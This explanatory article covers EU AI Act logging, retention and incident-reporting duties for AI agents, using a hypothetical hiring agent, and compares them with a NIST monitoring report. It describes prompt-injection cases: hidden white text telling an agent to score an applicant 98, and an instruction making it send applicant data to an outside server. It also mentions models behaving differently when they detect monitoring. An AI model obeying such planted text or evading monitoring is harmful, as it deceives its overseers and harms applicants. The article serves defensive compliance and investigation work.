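A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

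*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. Providers have the same duty under Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months is longer than many default retention periods. Unlike GitHub's default limit, a six-month period would have preserved the build logs from the March 2026 LiteLLM attack until CloudSEK published its findings.

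Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, as activeMind.legal's *Article 72* sets out. Where relevant, the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

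Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it, or two days in some urgent cases (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). The first report can be incomplete. Draft guidance from September 2025 would also require a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in ways that could affect the analysis (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). Security teams usually want to repair or replace a compromised system at once, as Hugging Face did, but they would need to notify the authorities first.

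The Act sets no deadline for reading the log after an event. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so it may start months after the incident if the provider rarely reads its logs. These articles have no equivalent of Dempsey and colleagues' test for continuous monitoring.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of them.

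| Duty | Annex III uses, such as hiring | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) and keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring by deployers (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026, on paper | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, but they probably bind almost nobody yet because the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from the later dates. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

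That exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If the software company sells its hiring agent to one customer before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the logging duties. But agents change often, and it is unclear under the amendment whether replacing an agent's underlying AI model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

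National market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, although some countries had yet to set theirs up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). If one company makes both the hiring agent and its underlying model, the European Commission's AI Office supervises it instead. The AI Office can order a company to keep any data the office considers necessary for checking compliance.

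### The unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12's three purposes into engineering requirements. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

Two standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common logging capabilities and an information model for logged events. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects logging to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that both were unfinished, with the international standard at its final draft and the European one at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. The planned European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is listed for publication on 14 June 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025)), which would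 leave providers of hiring systems less than six months to apply it.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on storage, retention, log protection and privacy. It links types of event to the purposes of logging and sets requirements for deciding which events to log, with continual reassessment. VDE, a German engineering association, adds that providers are to identify the events through risk management. Two providers of hiring agents could therefore follow the same standard but keep different logs if they identified different risks.

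### One hiring agent and its log

The retailer's agent reads each application, visits the applicant's portfolio website and gives a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter then decides whom to interview. Employment is an Annex III use, so Article 12 will apply from December 2027, but the article sets no minimum log contents for this agent. The table sorts the events in a run by how closely they fit the article's three purposes for logging.

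| Event | Does Article 12 require it? |
|---|---|
| The agent scores an applicant | Yes, since neither company could monitor the system without it |
| Someone changes the model, instructions or scoring criteria | Yes, if it could be a substantial modification |
| A tool fails or a run stops early | Yes, if it affects how the system operates |
| A recruiter accepts or overrides a score | Probably, to show how the system works in use |
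| Arguments of each tool call | Not by name |
| Text of the documents and web pages retrieved | Not by name |
| The agent's reasoning text | Not by name |
| Permissions in force | Not by name |

Suppose an applicant's portfolio page contains a sentence, in white text on a white background, that tells any AI reading it to give a score of 98. The agent obeys and the recruiter arranges an interview. A log with only the first four kinds of event would show a strong applicant and a normal decision. The tool arguments would show which page the agent visited, but the applicant could delete the sentence the next day. An investigator would need the text the agent retrieved to prove the attack. The reasoning text might also mention the instruction.

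The provider may still have to log the retrieved text. If its risk assessment lists prompt injection as a cause of unfair applicant rankings, the provider would struggle to argue that the text is irrelevant to identifying risks. The case for mandatory logging is weaker when an attack harms only the company. The European draft groups events around risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an attack that used the agent to steal the retailer's cloud passwords might fall outside the required log. The Act covers cybersecurity separately, in Article 15. An operator that wants to detect intruders from its logs should therefore treat Article 12 as a minimum.

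Some of the records may be inaccessible to both companies. The retailer might see only scores, while the software company holds the tool calls and a third company, which serves the model, holds the reasoning. Each company's retention duty covers only the logs it controls. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers of models and tools to specify in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to get access to the model company's records and to have them kept for as long as its own.

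### Why a full log is a risk

The agent's prompts contain names, addresses, employment histories and sometimes details of health or family life. Tool arguments may contain access keys. If the retailer receives 200 applications a day and keeps full logs for 180 days, the logs hold the personal details of up to 36,000 people. An intruder who gained access to the logs could read those details without breaking into the recruitment database.

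The same log also records when the recruiters start work, how long they spend on each applicant and how often they disagree with the agent. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Member states can also give workers stronger protection than the Act does, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Close surveillance might make the records less complete. Rao and colleagues note that some employees use AI services through personal accounts even though their employer provides authorised tools, and fear of being watched would give them another reason to do so.

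The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), continues to apply alongside the AI Act. It requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A retailer therefore can't justify keeping every prompt for years just by citing its logging duty.

Records can still identify people after their names are removed. Research that Rao and colleagues cite found that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help a third party identify its user, even if the agent's identifier revealed nothing. For example, a log entry recording that an applicant managed a particular shop until March might identify the applicant to anyone who worked there.

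### What privacy protection costs an investigator

Suppose a hidden instruction instead makes the agent send an applicant's details to an outside server. The harness could record the request in three ways:

| Record | What remains in the log |
|---|---|
| Full | Request to collect.example.net containing "Maria Novak, 12 Mill Lane, salary 31,000" |
| Redacted | Request to collect.example.net containing "[NAME], [ADDRESS], salary 31,000" |
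| Metadata only | Request to collect.example.net, 40 characters, 14:02:07, with a trace identifier |

All three versions show that data went to an unfamiliar server, so a detection rule based on destinations would work on any of them. Only the full record identifies the victim, so with either of the others the retailer might have to warn everyone whose file the agent had opened in that run.

**Redaction at source** removes personal details and secrets before the record leaves the harness, so neither a thief who steals the log nor an investigator can recover them. Redaction also misses some details. If a program finds 95% of personal details and an application contains ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one remains, assuming the errors are independent. Sensitive subjects are harder to find than names. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which detectors of personal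 information mostly missed sensitive sexual content. Operators can replace each name with a code calculated with a secret key, so that an investigator can still follow one applicant across several runs. Whoever holds the key can link the codes back to people, so the records are still personal data.

Storing prompts and documents separately from the traces, an option in the OpenTelemetry conventions, preserves the evidence but slows broad searches. An investigator who finds one poisoned portfolio page would want to search every other retrieved page for the same sentence, and would need access to the whole protected store to do so.

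**Short retention** limits how much a thief can take. Deleting content after 30 days would reduce the number of people whose details the retailer stores from 36,000 to 6,000. But if investigators learned of the attack on day 140, they would have only the metadata. Keeping flagged runs for longer would help only with attacks that triggered an alert.

The six-month minimum applies to the logs that Article 12 requires. The retailer can delete retrieved documents after 30 days if they are extra records, but not if they are part of those logs, unless another law allows it. A provider that wants to delete content early therefore has a reason to define the required log narrowly, which could exclude the documents that would have exposed the white-text attack.

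**Restricted access** keeps the full evidence but limits who can read it, for example by requiring two people to approve each search and recording what they looked at. These controls delay investigations. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its engineers' investigation of degraded answers in 2025, and a provider facing a two-day reporting deadline has little time to wait for approvals, so it should decide in advance who can grant emergency access. A model can also review the protected content and pass on only its alerts, but it then becomes another system with access to everything. Making the log tamper-evident doesn't replace access controls, because it doesn't stop anyone from reading the records.

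The retailer could reasonably remove passwords and access keys before they reach the hiring agent's logs, since investigators don't need working keys, and keep the metadata for a year. It could store applications and retrieved pages separately, under restricted access, for the legal minimum of six months. This treats the retrieved pages as part of the required log, which is the safer interpretation of the Act for an agent that reads text written by strangers.

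### The American approach

In the United States, NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI systems describes what practitioners find difficult but imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues sorted the comments from their workshops and literature review into six categories, shown here with an example for the hiring agent.

| Category | Question about the hiring agent | A difficulty in the report |
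|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still score test applications correctly? | Few reliable sets of correct answers exist |
| Operational | Does it run reliably on every server? | Logs are scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Do recruiters question its scores? | Operators make little use of telemetry about how people use AI |
| Security | Has a web page manipulated it? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
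| Compliance | Does it meet the law in each country? | Laws are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Do older people get fewer interviews? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Other problems affected all six categories. Participants lacked money, qualified staff and trusted monitoring standards, and saw few incentives to report incidents. Incident databases each use their own criteria. Participants also disagreed about how often to monitor (one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?") and who should do it.

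Proportionally more of the workshop comments were about human factors, while the literature focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. They counted comments and papers rather than failures, so their report can't show which problem does the most damage.

The report identifies the lack of mature, standard identifiers for agents as a security gap. Without them, an operator may struggle to tell which agent took an unexpected action, as METR found when many OpenAI runs shared one credential. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, a common protocol for granting software access to accounts, so that each agent has its own credentials. Such credentials would be more dependable than watermarks in an agent's text, which a hostile user may easily remove. They would also make it easier to track the person behind the agent, which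 raises the same privacy questions.

The EU will require monitoring before practitioners have agreed on how to do it, while NIST has documented the disagreement but requires nothing. *Monitoring AI systems in production*, a commentary by the lawyer Gauci, uses the NIST report to discuss this gap between regulation and technical capability. The American approach avoids writing immature methods into law, but it leaves companies with little incentive to report embarrassing incidents they find in their logs. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents.

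### Too vague or too heavy

Some critics think Article 12 could lead to logs that omit important information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. It contends that many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible or from nominal oversight. In the hiring example, a log could record that the recruiter clicked "accept" without showing whether the recruiter had opened the application. The paper's account of what causes harm is persuasive, but logging how carefully each recruiter read would be much more intrusive.

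The European Parliament and Council amended the Act partly because the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", which they attributed to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. They also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring after sale with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027. An American participant in the NIST workshops complained about compliance in general, describing months of waiting for approval to begin even low-risk studies with people.

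Vague rules can also make compliance more expensive. A provider that doesn't know which events an authority will ask for may log everything, then pay to store and protect it. The voluntary template gives providers more freedom but does little to remove this uncertainty. A short list of minimum contents for agents, like the one for biometric systems, would help with both complaints. It could include the tool called, the destination of any outgoing data, the permissions in force and the person who approved the result. None of these requires storing an applicant's file, although the last would still identify a member of staff. But a fixed list would soon be out of date, and some providers would record only what it requires.

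Even a clear list would not ensure that anyone could find the records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. The retailer could check this by picking an applicant it rejected five months ago and asking its staff for the complete record of that decision.
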